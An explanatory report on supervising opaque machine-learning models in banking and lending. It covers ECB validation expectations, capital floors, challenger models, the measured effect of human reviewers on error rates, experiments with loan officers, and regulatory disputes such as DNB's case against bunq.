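The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, has more leverage over the models they use to calculate their capital requirements. Banks must hold capital to absorb losses, and riskier loans require more of it. A large bank needs the ECB's permission to measure that risk with its own models. In June 2024, such models covered about 60% of these banks' risk-weighted credit exposures, a measure that counts riskier loans more heavily.

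In July 2025, the ECB (2025) added a section on machine learning to its guide to these models. The guide is the ECB's interpretation of the law, not law, but a bank that ignores it may have trouble getting a model approved. The ECB wants machine learning models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. A June 2026 update left these expectations in place, according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026).

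The consultancy iason's *Argo Collection* (2025) describes the expectations in detail. Validators should test a model on data that the developers did not use, including data from a different period. They should also check how much its results depend on technical settings and on the randomness of training. To test for randomness, a validator could build the model twice from the same data with different random starting points. If both versions predict default equally well but disagree about 40 of 1,000 applicants, chance has decided those 40 cases. The validator can discover this without knowing why either version refused anyone.

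The ECB expects banks to record the random starting points and, where it matters, the order of the training data, so that an independent expert can rebuild the model. Banks should use explanation tools to look for the causes of poor performance, and check at least once a year that these tools are suitable. They should also treat excessive or unjustified overrides as a possible sign that the model is weak.

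Some models recalibrate themselves as new data arrive. A bank that wants to use one must justify the choice, prevent material changes from taking effect automatically, and notice when a series of small changes adds up to a material one. These requirements address the problem of the restarting count, because a validator needs to know when the tested model has become a different one. iason's summary of an ECB speech reports the ECB's more general view that initial validation alone cannot address the risks of AI.

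The contrast with the United States is limited because the ECB's guide covers models for calculating capital, while the US guidance covers models throughout a bank. The ECB's guide is still relevant to credit decisions, since European banks must also use the ratings from their capital models in those decisions, but a model that only stops suspicious payments would fall outside the guide.

Since 1 October 2026, the ECB has also allowed a bank to start using a materially changed credit risk model shortly after it submits a complete application, provided the bank's internal control function credibly confirms that the model meets the rules. The ECB (2026) can still require an inspection first in sensitive cases. In other cases, it sets a floor at 98% of the current risk weights until an on-site investigation has taken place, which limits what the bank can gain from the change.

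Suppose a bank has €1 billion of loans with an average risk weight of 50% and must hold capital equal to 8% of the weighted amount, which is €40 million. A new model lowers the average weight to 40%, which would reduce the requirement to €32 million. With the floor, the weight can fall only to 49%, so the bank must still hold €39.2 million. If the new model is wrong, the bank will have reduced its capital by €0.8 million instead of €8 million. The floor does not protect applicants whom the new model wrongly refuses.

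### Limiting the damage

The ECB's floor works like a compensating control, a safeguard that a firm or supervisor applies because nobody can fully explain or verify a system. The simplest kind is a limit on use. A lender could let an opaque model decide only on loans of up to £3,000, which would cap its exposure on 600 approvals at £1.8 million. It could also restrict the model to applicants who resemble those in its training data. Because a cap on loan size doesn't protect the people the lender refuses, the lender could let the model approve applications by itself but send all proposed refusals to staff. The US guidance lists limits on use as an option when a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete.

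A challenger model is a second model, often an older or simpler one, that assesses the same cases. Suppose that, out of 1,000 applicants, an opaque model approves 45 whom an old scorecard would refuse, and refuses 25 whom the scorecard would approve. The lender will eventually learn whether the 45 repay, but it must lend to some of the 25 to learn whether they would. Lending to a random sample of these 25 should cost less than lending to a random sample of all 400 refused applicants, because the scorecard rates the 25 as good risks. If the lender built both models from the same past loans, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks, since both may make the same errors.

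In a stress test, the bank changes the inputs to imitate bad conditions, for instance by cutting every applicant's income by 20% and doubling the number of recent job losses. A sound credit model should then approve fewer people. If it approves more, the bank has found a fault without having to explain how the model works. For the models covered by its guide, the ECB expects results under stress to be plausible and not overly optimistic. The method tests only the scenarios someone thinks of, and a model's behaviour in a mild recession may not predict its behaviour in a severe one.

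More frequent testing and closer monitoring can reveal faults sooner. They are most useful if the bank decides in advance what result would make it act. The US guidance describes banks setting performance thresholds and considering whether to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild a model that persistently misses them. If a bank sets its threshold after seeing the results, it can always choose one that the model meets. An examiner can check whether the threshold came first by comparing its date with that of the test.

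### What supervisors can see for themselves

These checks all produce evidence inside the firm, and supervisors need the data and skills to question it. On 25 May 2026, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, published a toolkit to help them. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes its three layers: areas that may need closer attention; tools and sample questions on governance, outside suppliers, disclosure and record-keeping; and suggested indicators of how firms use AI, with ways to collect them. The toolkit is not binding and applies to everything from conventional machine learning to AI agents.

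XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026) highlights measures including inventories of firms' AI systems, logs of their outcomes, and evidence that the underlying data are good enough to prevent bias. The logs are especially valuable when a system is opaque, because a supervisor can draw its own random sample from them. The 3/n calculation does not apply if the firm chooses the cases.

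The FSB has looked at the problem across the whole financial system. Its 2025 report on monitoring AI adoption discussed indicators such as how far firms depend on the same few providers and how easily they could replace them. These indicators can help a supervisor spot risks that no individual firm would notice. For example, if ten lenders buy the same score, an update could make all ten refuse the same people. A supervisor can't use the indicators to check whether any one decision was right.

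Few authorities are equipped to watch for such patterns as they develop. IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026) reports from a member survey that supervisors get most of their data through regular reporting, examinations and meetings with firms. They use sector-wide surveys infrequently, and only a few have tools for real-time monitoring. Most respondents do not use AI in this monitoring. Some supervisors use it for other work. The OCC, for example, disclosed that it had prepared its November framework with the help of AI and that a person had reviewed and approved the text.

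Access to data seems to be a more basic obstacle than software. XBRL International's *IOSCO maps the rise of SupTech, and AI’s appetite for good data* (2026) reports that when IOSCO asked 49 authorities what makes supervisory technology possible, they pointed to data access. A separate IOSCO review, covered by A-Team Insight, found that regulators in Europe and North America generally had advanced systems for watching markets but struggled to identify which orders came from algorithms. A supervisor that can't identify those orders can't draw a random sample of them to check. In Asia-Pacific and emerging markets, regulators often cited a lack of funding, and some had outdated technology.

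Even well-resourced authorities have limited time. The ECB carried out 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025, and banks' own requests for approval triggered more than 90% of them. That left at most seven for models the ECB had other reasons to inspect. Its new approval process is meant to free inspectors for models that look riskier, such as those whose results differ sharply from other banks'. A supervisor can make this comparison better than any bank because it can see several banks' models. If nine banks assign similar borrowers a default risk of about 4% and a tenth assigns them 1%, the supervisor has a good reason to visit the tenth, even if nobody there can explain the model.

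## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

A lender that cannot explain its model may have staff check the model's decisions before they take effect. Reviewers can correct the model's mistakes, but they can also overturn correct decisions.

Suppose the system gets a share e of its decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share d of those errors and wrongly reverses a share f of the decisions that were right. The final error rate is:

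e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first part covers the errors the reviewer missed, and the second covers the errors the reviewer introduced. If e is 5%, d is 40% and f is 4%, the final rate is 3% + 3.8% = 6.8%. Out of 1,000 decisions, the reviewer removes 20 of the system's 50 errors but adds 38, so the lender would have made fewer mistakes without the review.

Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer reverses more wrong decisions than right ones. When the system errs 5% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. This ratio must exceed 4 at a 20% error rate and 99 at a 1% error rate. An employee who improved on an old model's decisions may therefore make a more accurate model's decisions worse, even if they review in the same way.

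This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are. Suppose the 1,000 decisions are all approvals of car loans, and an error is a loan that will default. In the earlier example, the lender lost £5,400 on each default and earned £600 on each repaid loan. The reviewer saves the lender £108,000 by stopping 20 defaults and costs it £22,800 by turning away 38 good borrowers. The lender is £85,200 better off even though the number of errors has gone up. The 38 people who should have had a loan are worse off, so a supervisor concerned with the lender's soundness and one concerned with its customers could disagree about whether the review works.

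### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The values of d and f are empirical, and researchers have tried to measure how well people do. In summer 2023, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, tested 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

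The applicants were 528 members of the public who had taken part in an earlier stage. In the lending version, each applicant received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points, and chose how much to repay. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. Bankers earned whatever one of their chosen applicants had repaid. In the hiring version, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes, and the professionals earned more if they had hired someone who worked quickly.

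About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw grades from a "generic" model that used the applicants' gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "fair" model that did not. The researchers told the professionals which kind of model they had and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The bankers followed the two models equally often, but didn't follow either very much. When a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the better-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The table shows how many points the bankers' chosen applicants repaid on average, and how many they would have repaid if the bankers had always followed the model's advice.

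| | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants the bankers chose | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Applicants the model recommended | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |

The bankers gained almost nothing from the models' advice. The average applicant repaid 108 points, so the bankers did no better than chance with or without it. The advice may not have been quite as good as it looks, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants.

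The professionals did not filter out the discriminatory part of the advice either. The generic model favoured Germans, and people who used it became less likely to choose Italians. The effect on gender is less clear. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that professionals without AI tended to favour women, those with the fair model favoured neither sex, and those with the generic model favoured men. In the full report's detailed analysis, the model's grades for gender had only a marginal influence. The bankers who had no AI did not discriminate by gender or nationality, so the bias seen without AI came from the hiring half of the experiment.

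The researchers describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias. The professionals reversed many recommendations, but they were not much more likely to reverse wrong ones than correct ones. German professionals also still favoured German applicants when they used the fair model, which did not use nationality.

The experiment differs from work in a loan department. The stakes were a few euros, the task was unfamiliar, and participants were not approving decisions that software had already made. The last difference could matter a good deal, because a clerk who must make an effort to change a decision may accept more of the software's decisions than a banker choosing freely between two applicants.

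### Two earlier experiments and why the results differ

In March 2019, Green and Chen asked 732 people online to estimate how likely borrowers were to default (*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*). Most had no special knowledge of lending. Each saw 40 real loans from the American company Lending Club and earned more for accurate predictions. The score for each prediction was 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome was 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. Predicting a 30% chance of default would therefore score 0.91 if the borrower repaid and 0.51 if they defaulted.

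Some participants worked alone, while others saw a model's prediction in one of five formats. Four of the formats reliably made people more accurate than those working alone. The best had people write down their own prediction before seeing the model's, then let them revise it. The exception was the format that told people after each prediction what had happened to the loan. This is a little surprising, because the professionals in the JRC study complained about the lack of such feedback. One possible reason is that people can learn little from a single outcome, since four out of five borrowers with a 20% risk of default will repay.

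Participants could not judge their own accuracy or the model's under any of the formats, and they did not rely on the model more when it performed better. This was true even when the format explained which features had raised or lowered the predicted risk. In a parallel test on criminal defendants, participants scored 0.768 on average and the model scored 0.803. Green and Chen caution that laypeople's behaviour does not directly show how loan officers would behave.

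A field experiment with working lenders had a more encouraging result. In *Machine plus man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) studied suppliers that sell goods to other businesses on credit. These lenders subscribed to a service whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. The researchers gave a random half of the lenders a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit. Their 2019 working paper, *Machine + Man*, covers 428 lenders and nearly 500,000 borrowers.

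Lenders with the slider departed further from the model's recommendations, and the share of their credit that went overdue fell by 13% more than it did for other lenders. Almost all of this improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. When several suppliers were competing for a customer, lenders with the slider had worse payment results than the others. Their sales orders grew much faster, so they may have accepted this risk deliberately.

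These results cover only two months after the lenders got the slider, and the researchers did not register in advance which groups of borrowers they would compare. Costello also sat on the scoring company's advisory board. The random assignment is still a strength because it makes it unlikely that the slider went to better lenders.

The results probably differ mainly because only some of the people had information that the model lacked. In the JRC's experiment, the professionals saw the same facts about each applicant that the generic model used, and in Green and Chen's loan test the participants saw the same seven features that the model used. Both groups could beat the model only by weighing those facts better, and such models are good at weighing facts. The suppliers dealt with their customers regularly and knew things that were not in the model's data. For example, one customer had promised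 to pay eventually because the supplier had given it generous terms from the start.

The suppliers could also choose when to step in. Each had more than 7,000 borrowers on average and did not have to assess every one. Someone who changes only the limits of customers they know well can correct some errors while leaving most of the model's good recommendations alone, which keeps f low. A professional who has to choose between two strangers 12 times can't be selective.

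### Newer evidence from loan officers

Later studies of real loans are broadly consistent with this explanation. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) examined a financial technology company where loan officers decide on small business loans after seeing an AI model's recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond the recommendations when they used more soft information, which is knowledge that is hard to put into a database, such as an impression of how well an owner runs the shop. They added less when there were agency issues, meaning that their interests differed from the company's. For example, an officer who earns a commission on each loan has a reason to approve weak applications.

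*Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, compared software with human underwriters rather than testing people who review software. It reports 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates on the loans the algorithm underwrote. People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the human underwriters did much worse as loans became riskier and more complex. Lenders often send these loans to staff. This does not contradict the slider experiment, because a loan officer does not necessarily know something extra about a complex application.

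Reviewers may do better if their employer tells them to question the software. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. In some cases, disagreeing with the AI led to better outcomes for lenders and borrowers. The professionals in the JRC's experiment disagreed with their models constantly and gained nothing, so a general instruction to be sceptical is unlikely to be enough. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends setting guidelines on when to override a recommendation and showing reviewers data on their own performance and biases.

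All of these studies concern lending, hiring or court cases, so their findings don't apply directly to an analyst checking card fraud or an employee reading a language model's summary.

### Why reviewers agree with a wrong answer

The JRC's professionals trusted their models too little, but supervisors worry more that reviewers will trust them too much. Automation bias can make a reviewer search a file for reasons why the software is right. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of the EU's attempt to counter this bias by making overseers aware of it. Awareness alone may not change much, since the JRC's professionals knew that the generic model could lead them to discriminate and followed it as often as the fair one.

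Time pressure encourages reviewers to agree with the system. The clerk in the earlier example had 54 seconds for each application. Accepting a recommendation takes one click, while rejecting it means finding the error, choosing another outcome and perhaps writing down a reason. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the clerk can do about 900 a month and has to accept the other 9,100 recommendations without one. Even if the clerk found every error in the files they checked, their d would be only 9%, unless they could tell which files were more likely to contain errors.

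A reviewer also needs a source of information other than the system. Suppose a language model summarises a loan application and gives the applicant's rent as £900 a month, when the figure in the tenancy agreement is £1,900. The summary will be internally consistent, and the recommendation will follow from it. An employee who reads only the summary has no chance of noticing the mistake, however experienced they are, but could find it in a minute by checking the agreement.

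Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020) describe another cause in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, which draws on work by France's banking and insurance supervisor, the ACPR, with financial firms on their AI systems. They warn that staff may feel more responsible when they contradict an algorithm than when they confirm its decision. Suppose the software recommends refusing an applicant who, in the loan officer's judgement, has a 95% chance of repaying. With the car loan figures, lending would earn the firm £300 on average (0.95 × £600 − 0.05 × £5,400). If the officer approves the loan and the borrower defaults, the file will show who overruled the software, but if the officer refuses a borrower who would have repaid, nobody will find out. An officer who thinks mainly about their own position will therefore let the refusal stand.

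### What an override rate can reveal

The override rate, the share of the system's outputs that reviewers change, is the easiest evidence for a supervisor to obtain. In the formula's terms, it is e × d + (1 − e) × f, so very different combinations of e, d and f can produce the same rate. The clerk in the earlier example changed 100 of 10,000 recommendations, or 1%. The table gives three possible explanations for that rate.

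| | System's errors | Errors the clerk corrected | Correct outputs the clerk reversed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful clerk | 100 | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| Poor system, clerk who misses most errors | 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 920 |
| Mediocre system, clerk who changes files at random | 500 | 5 | 95 | 590 |

An examiner who read the 100 changed files could identify the random clerk, because 95 of the changes were mistakes. But the other two clerks would look the same, because each got 90 of the 100 changes right. They differ in the 9,900 recommendations each accepted, which contain 10 errors in the first case and 910 in the second.

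A high override rate can be just as ambiguous. Dupont and colleagues describe machine learning systems that send suspected money laundering directly to compliance staff for review. If 2 of every 100 such alerts are genuine, a perfect analyst will dismiss 98. An analyst who dismisses all 100 without reading them will have almost the same override rate but miss both genuine cases.

Examiners can't establish how much reviewers rely on a system just by asking them. In the JRC's experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found no significant relationship between how much people said they had relied on the AI and how often they followed its recommendations. An employee who tells an examiner that they consider every recommendation carefully could be sincere but mistaken.

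Planting errors is a more direct test of whether reviewers catch mistakes. The firm adds files with recommendations it knows are wrong to the reviewer's queue, and makes sure that the resulting decisions never reach a customer. Of 100 such files, the careful clerk in the table would catch about 90, the clerk with the poor system about 9 and the random clerk about 1. The firm also needs to add files with recommendations it knows are right, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

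The test's value depends on which errors the firm plants. A misplaced decimal point is easy to invent and easy to spot, but when a model slightly overestimates the risk of self-employed applicants, no single file looks odd. Reviewers may also become more alert if planted errors are much more common than real ones, and the test will then overstate how well they normally catch mistakes. A supervisor should therefore ask how the firm chose the errors as well as how many the staff found.

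In a blind second review, another employee decides a sample of the same cases without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The firm then checks the original documents wherever the two differ. Suppose it samples 300 recommendations that the clerk accepted. If the system is accurate and the clerk careful, the sample will probably contain no errors. With the poor system it will contain about 28, and a competent second reviewer should find many of them. But disagreement does not prove that the software was wrong. The JRC's bankers chose no better than chance without AI, and a second reviewer like them would often disagree with a good model.

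Firms can also build a test into the daily work by having reviewers record a view before they see the software's, as in Green and Chen's most successful format. Green and Chen measure the model's influence as:

I = (final view − first view) ÷ (model's prediction − first view)

If a loan officer first estimates a 20% risk of default, sees that the model predicts 40% and settles on 35%, the officer has moved 15 of the 20 percentage points towards the prediction, so the model's influence is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the officer ignored the model, and 1 means they adopted its answer. An average close to 1 over thousands of files would suggest that the officer's own judgement has little effect on the final estimates, which is relevant to the legal tests of whether a person had a real part in a decision. It would not show that the decisions were bad, because the model may deserve that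 much trust. Recording a first estimate takes extra time, and a hurried officer could make the measure useless by typing in any number to get to the model's prediction.

### From the formula to the supervisors' tests

To correct an error, a reviewer must notice it and then change the decision. A loan officer who notices half of the system's errors and changes the decision in 80% of those cases corrects 40% of all the errors. Training could help the officer notice more errors, but it might not raise the share of noticed errors that the officer corrects if the officer fears the consequences of overriding the system.

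Supervisors' conditions for meaningful oversight cover both noticing an error and correcting it. The OCC sets four, according to the National Law Review. Expertise, information and capacity mostly affect whether the reviewer notices an error, while authority affects whether they can correct it. The Financial Stability Board adds incentive. Without it, an officer could meet all four OCC conditions and still leave a wrong refusal uncorrected for the reason the French supervisor gave.

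The experiments suggest that a reviewer needs to meet all of these conditions. The JRC's bankers had complete authority over their choices and earned more if they chose well, but they had no information beyond what the model used and no way to learn from their results. The suppliers with the slider had their own knowledge of their customers, were allowed to act on it and had a commercial interest in getting paid.

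An examiner can look for evidence of each condition. How often reviewers catch planted errors is some evidence of their expertise, and the examiner can check system logs to see whether they opened the original documents or only the summary. The number of files reviewed per hour gives an idea of capacity. If staff need a manager's signature to override the software but not to agree with it, they have less authority than their job description suggests. Incentive is harder to document, but an examiner could compare what happened to the last few employees whose overrides turned out badly with what happened to those who accepted equally wrong recommendations.

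## Is a human decision easier to supervise than an automated one?

An examiner may not find a decision easier to understand just because a person made it. A reviewer's own account of their work is poor evidence of how they did it, which is why firms plant errors and arrange blind second reviews.

### What a person can offer an examiner

There are good reasons to assume that a human decision is easier to supervise than an automated one. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant whose income looks sufficient. An examiner can ask why, then follow up by asking which document the officer doubted and whether a letter from the employer would have changed the decision. The examiner can compare the answers with the file and with what colleagues say about similar cases.

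A person can also notice facts that nobody designed a system to record. If an applicant's earnings stopped for three months last year, a model may classify the income as unstable, while an officer who finds a hospital letter in the file can see that the cause has passed. An officer may also notice that payslips from three unrelated employers contain the same spelling mistake, and report a fraud that the lender had no rule to detect.

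Finally, a person can lose a bonus, a job or the right to work in the industry for breaking the rules. This risk, which software does not face, may make them more careful. But it also gives them a reason to distort their answers to supervisors, which can make questioning them less useful.

### Running the decision again

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that human decisions are in some ways more opaque than automated ones. The paper is about American discrimination law and screening decisions, in which someone chooses from a pool of applicants. A manager accused of favouring men may lie, or may not know whether they did. Psychological research suggests that people make many choices automatically and construct their reasons afterwards, so the manager can't reliably say what they would have done if the same applicant had been a man. They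 may also have little to remember, since recruiters in one eye-tracking study the paper cites spent an average of six seconds on each CV.

Statistics don't always help. If a firm has hired ten people in five years and twenty qualifications might have mattered, an investigator will struggle to find two candidates similar enough to compare.

Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can predict everything a program will do by reading its code, but they argue that an examiner can rerun a refused application with one input changed, such as the applicant's sex. They describe this kind of experiment as impossible with humans, which goes a little too far, since one of them, Sendhil Mullainathan, co-wrote a well-known 2004 study that sent employers invented CVs under different names. But such tests are slow. If a loan officer needs half an hour per file, 500 pairs of invented applications would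 take 500 hours, and officers who noticed the test might change their behaviour. A scoring program could process the same pairs in seconds and would score them the same way as real ones.

The argument depends on records. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the program that scores applicants from the program that uses past cases to build it. People make the important choices when they set up the second program, so an examiner needs records of those choices as well as the score.

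| What the lender must keep | What an examiner can do with it |
|---|---|
| The scoring program, in the version that made the decision | Run a case again with one input changed |
| The outcome that developers told it to predict | Ask whether this was a reasonable aim, such as default and not just late payment |
| Every input that developers made available, used or not | Look for omissions that put one group at a disadvantage |
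| The past cases it learned from | Check whether they misrepresent some applicants |
| The training procedure | Train another model on the same material and see whether it predicts much better |

The last check can expose sabotage. If outsiders easily build a more accurate model from the same data, the lender's developers were either careless or pursuing a goal other than accuracy.

Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without these records, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Their argument also excludes systems that retrain constantly, because firms may not store enough data to reconstruct the system as it was at a given moment. The argument dates from 2019 and fits a fixed credit-scoring model much better than a language model that can give different answers to the same question, or one whose vendor has withdrawn the old version.

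Even with a fixed model, an examiner who changes one input to test it can miss a problem. If the model uses postcode as a stand-in for race, changing the recorded race will not affect the score, so the examiner also has to compare results across many applicants.

### Pandemic loans and mortgages

Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, made that kind of comparison for the Paycheck Protection Program, the US government's pandemic support for small businesses. Private lenders made the loans, but the government guaranteed them in full and fixed their terms, so lenders had no reason to prefer firms with lower credit risk. Lenders received far more applications than they could process, and mostly chose whom to serve first.

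The researchers estimated the race of business owners from their names and locations for 4.2 million loans. Black-owned firms received 3.3% of the loans from small banks and 26.5% of those from financial technology lenders, which had automated the most. But the two types of lender differ in many other ways, including where they operate and how small a loan they can profitably make.

A stronger test used 20 small and medium-sized banks that automated processing tasks, such as checking documents and eligibility, while the programme was running. On average, the share of these banks' loans that went to Black-owned firms rose from 4.4% to 12%. Part of that rise would probably have happened anyway, so Howell and colleagues compared the 20 with similar banks that had not automated. The two groups had followed the same trend until the switch. Automation added about 6 percentage points to the share,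 or 4.3 after the researchers allowed for loan size, location and other characteristics of the firms.

The researchers also studied some 280,000 loan applications that an online marketplace had distributed among lenders almost at random. At conventional lenders, Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than similar firms to get a loan from the lender that received their application. There was no gap at the financial technology lenders.

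Some of the benefit arose because automated lenders made smaller loans and reached neglected areas. Howell and colleagues think less discrimination by staff explains part of the rest, because automation had a larger effect in places with more racial hostility, measured by racist internet searches among other things. They call this evidence suggestive. One of them works for Ocrolus, a company that analyses financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data, though not the dates on which the 20 banks automated.

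The study provides little evidence about machine-learned credit models, because the software verified payrolls and did not predict defaults, so it had no lending history from which to learn a bias. The size of the effect may also differ in ordinary lending. Banks in the study had a queue of equally profitable applicants, so they lost almost nothing by passing over a Black-owned firm. In ordinary lending they would lose business, which might restrain discrimination, but their staff would also meet more applicants in person, which might increase discrimination.

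Evidence from mortgage lending, where credit risk does matter, suggests otherwise. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that automated underwriting systems approved minority applicants less often even though the systems did not use race. Those applicants tended to have lower credit scores and more debt relative to their assets. Such risk factors explained most of the racial gap in lenders' own refusals. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, at least partly because of risks the researchers could not observe directly. Automating the decision would therefore probably have done little to close the gap in this market.

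The two studies are compatible because they cover different tasks. Their methods may be as useful to a supervisor as their results. Neither study relied on asking loan officers for their reasons, and Bhutta and colleagues used the software's recommendations to detect risks missing from their own data. A lender whose staff decide everything has no such recommendations to check against.

### bunq against its supervisor

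Supervisors can also be wary of an automated process because it replaces something familiar. To guard against money laundering, Dutch law requires banks to establish the purpose and intended nature of their relationship with each customer. The obvious way to do this is to ask, but the online bank bunq assumed that most new retail customers would behave like its existing ones, and gave them a "regular user profile" it had built with data analysis and AI. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* gives examples of the profile's limits: an age of 18 to 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of no more than €10,000. bunq kept checking whether customers still fitted the profile, and questioned those who did not.

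In 2019, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank and banking supervisor, ordered bunq to change its approach. According to Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed*, DNB argued that bunq was guessing an account's purpose and learning the real one only from later transactions, and that it could not recognise unusual behaviour if every retail customer started with the same profile.

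The Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, rejected both arguments on 18 October 2022. The law required a bank's checks to let it assess the risk a customer poses, but did not prescribe a method. A reasoned assumption could be enough. Because the tribunal found bunq's profile acceptable, it also rejected the claim that the profile left bunq unable to monitor transactions. According to Computable, a Dutch technology publication, DNB could not explain why bunq had to question business customers to obtain certain information, or show that data analysis was inadequate for checking retail customers.

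bunq did not win on everything. The tribunal agreed that it had failed to investigate where some customers' money came from, and had broken the rules on politicians and other prominent officials, who pose a higher risk of corruption. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) adds a failure to identify the ultimate owners of business customers. bunq (2022) presented the ruling as a victory for modern technology over an antiquated strategy. More exactly, DNB had not proved that the technology failed.

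A supervisor can criticise a bank's method after reading its procedures. Criticising the results takes more work because the supervisor has to find customers for whom the checks went wrong, and nobody knows how much money laundering a bank has missed. DNB's *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), its decision on bunq's objection, describes an investigation that began in spring 2022, before the ruling, and concentrated on high-risk customers. DNB examined 36 files and found inadequate monitoring in 24. One young customer's transactions were unusual for someone of that age, but the system produced no alerts. In other files, the system flagged some payments but not comparable or larger ones.

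DNB fined bunq €2.6 million in May 2025 based on four of these files. *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025) reports that bunq appealed to a court that November. DNB did not need to show that the four customers were typical, because the law requires adequate checks on every customer. For the same reason, the 24 failures in 36 files do not give an error rate for the whole bank.

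The dispute also involved DNB's own outlier-detection model, which it had used to help choose which private customers' files to read. When bunq complained of bias and a "black box", DNB replied that its staff had made the final selection, a defence a bank might also use.

In July 2026, the Dutch central bank (DNB) fined ABN Amro €8.5 million after examining five files. According to The Straits Times' *Dutch central bank fines ABN Amro $12.5 million*, the bank had not properly investigated warning signs such as large cash withdrawals. Regulators can check whether anyone at a bank followed up a warning, however much of the bank's monitoring is automated.

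### When people and software share a decision

bunq's monitoring combined software with human analysts, and the two left very different records. The system logged its alerts. Analysts reviewed them one at a time or in batches, and when they worked in batches they left some alerts with no recorded assessment. bunq insisted that they had looked at every one. DNB answered that the bank bears the risk of poor records. Where analysts did record a reason for closing an alert, they chose it from a standard list, which makes files uniform but reveals little about what the analyst saw.

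Kleinberg and colleagues mention such mixed processes only in footnotes. They observe that, with proper records, an examiner can see exactly when a person overrode the software, but that the reasons for each override are ambiguous, as they are for other human decisions. Suppose, for example, that a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and that the groups are equally likely to repay. The lender's software approves 600 applicants from each group, and loan officers may override it in either direction.

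| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the software | 600 | 600 |
| Refusals that officers changed to approvals | 80 | 20 |
| Approvals that officers changed to refusals | 10 | 50 |
| **Final approvals** | **670** | **570** |

The software is neutral between the groups, so an examiner who tested only the software would find nothing wrong. But officers changed 8% of its decisions, and those changes created a 10-percentage-point gap between the groups.

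The table shows where the gap arose, but not whether it was justified. Officers may have had information that the software lacked. Suppose 100 of the refused applicants in each group had sent proof of a new job, and officers approved 60 of them in group A and 15 in group B. "New job" would be accurate in all 75 approved files, but it would be a poor explanation of the difference between the groups. If officers had also telephoned applicants in group A to suggest sending the proof, the files might not mention the calls.

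Loan officers can influence the software's score as well as override it. If an officer asks an applicant about overtime and enters a higher income, the officer has helped to produce the score, but this will not be visible unless the lender logs who changed each input. The score also influences officers, because they see it before they decide. An examiner can rerun the software with an applicant's income raised by £5,000 and find that it would have approved the loan, but cannot rerun the officer's decision to find out whether the officer would have overridden that approval.

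The two effects may cancel out. If the software approved 650 applicants from group A and 550 from group B, and officers' overrides brought both to 600, the final figures would look fair. A supervisor who checked only those figures would miss the fault in the software until the lender cut its staff and the gap appeared.

Repayments offer one way to test the officers' judgement. Suppose that, of the applicants the officers approved after the software rejected them, 12 of the 80 in group A default and none of the 20 in group B do. If both sets had carried the same 15% risk, there would be only about a 4% chance of no defaults in group B, so the officers were probably demanding more of group B. The examiner cannot use this test for the 50 people in group B whom the software accepted and the officers turned away, because they never received a loan. For those decisions, the examiner has only the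 reasons the officers wrote down.

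## What can people control when decisions are too fast to review?

Many payment businesses could never employ enough people to review every decision. If a proper check takes three minutes, an employee with 420 working minutes a day can check 140 payments. A bank that handles 50,000 payments a day would need about 357 reviewers, and more to cover holidays and busy hours. Even then, the reviewers would be too slow for some payments, such as instant transfers in euros, which must arrive within ten seconds under EU law.

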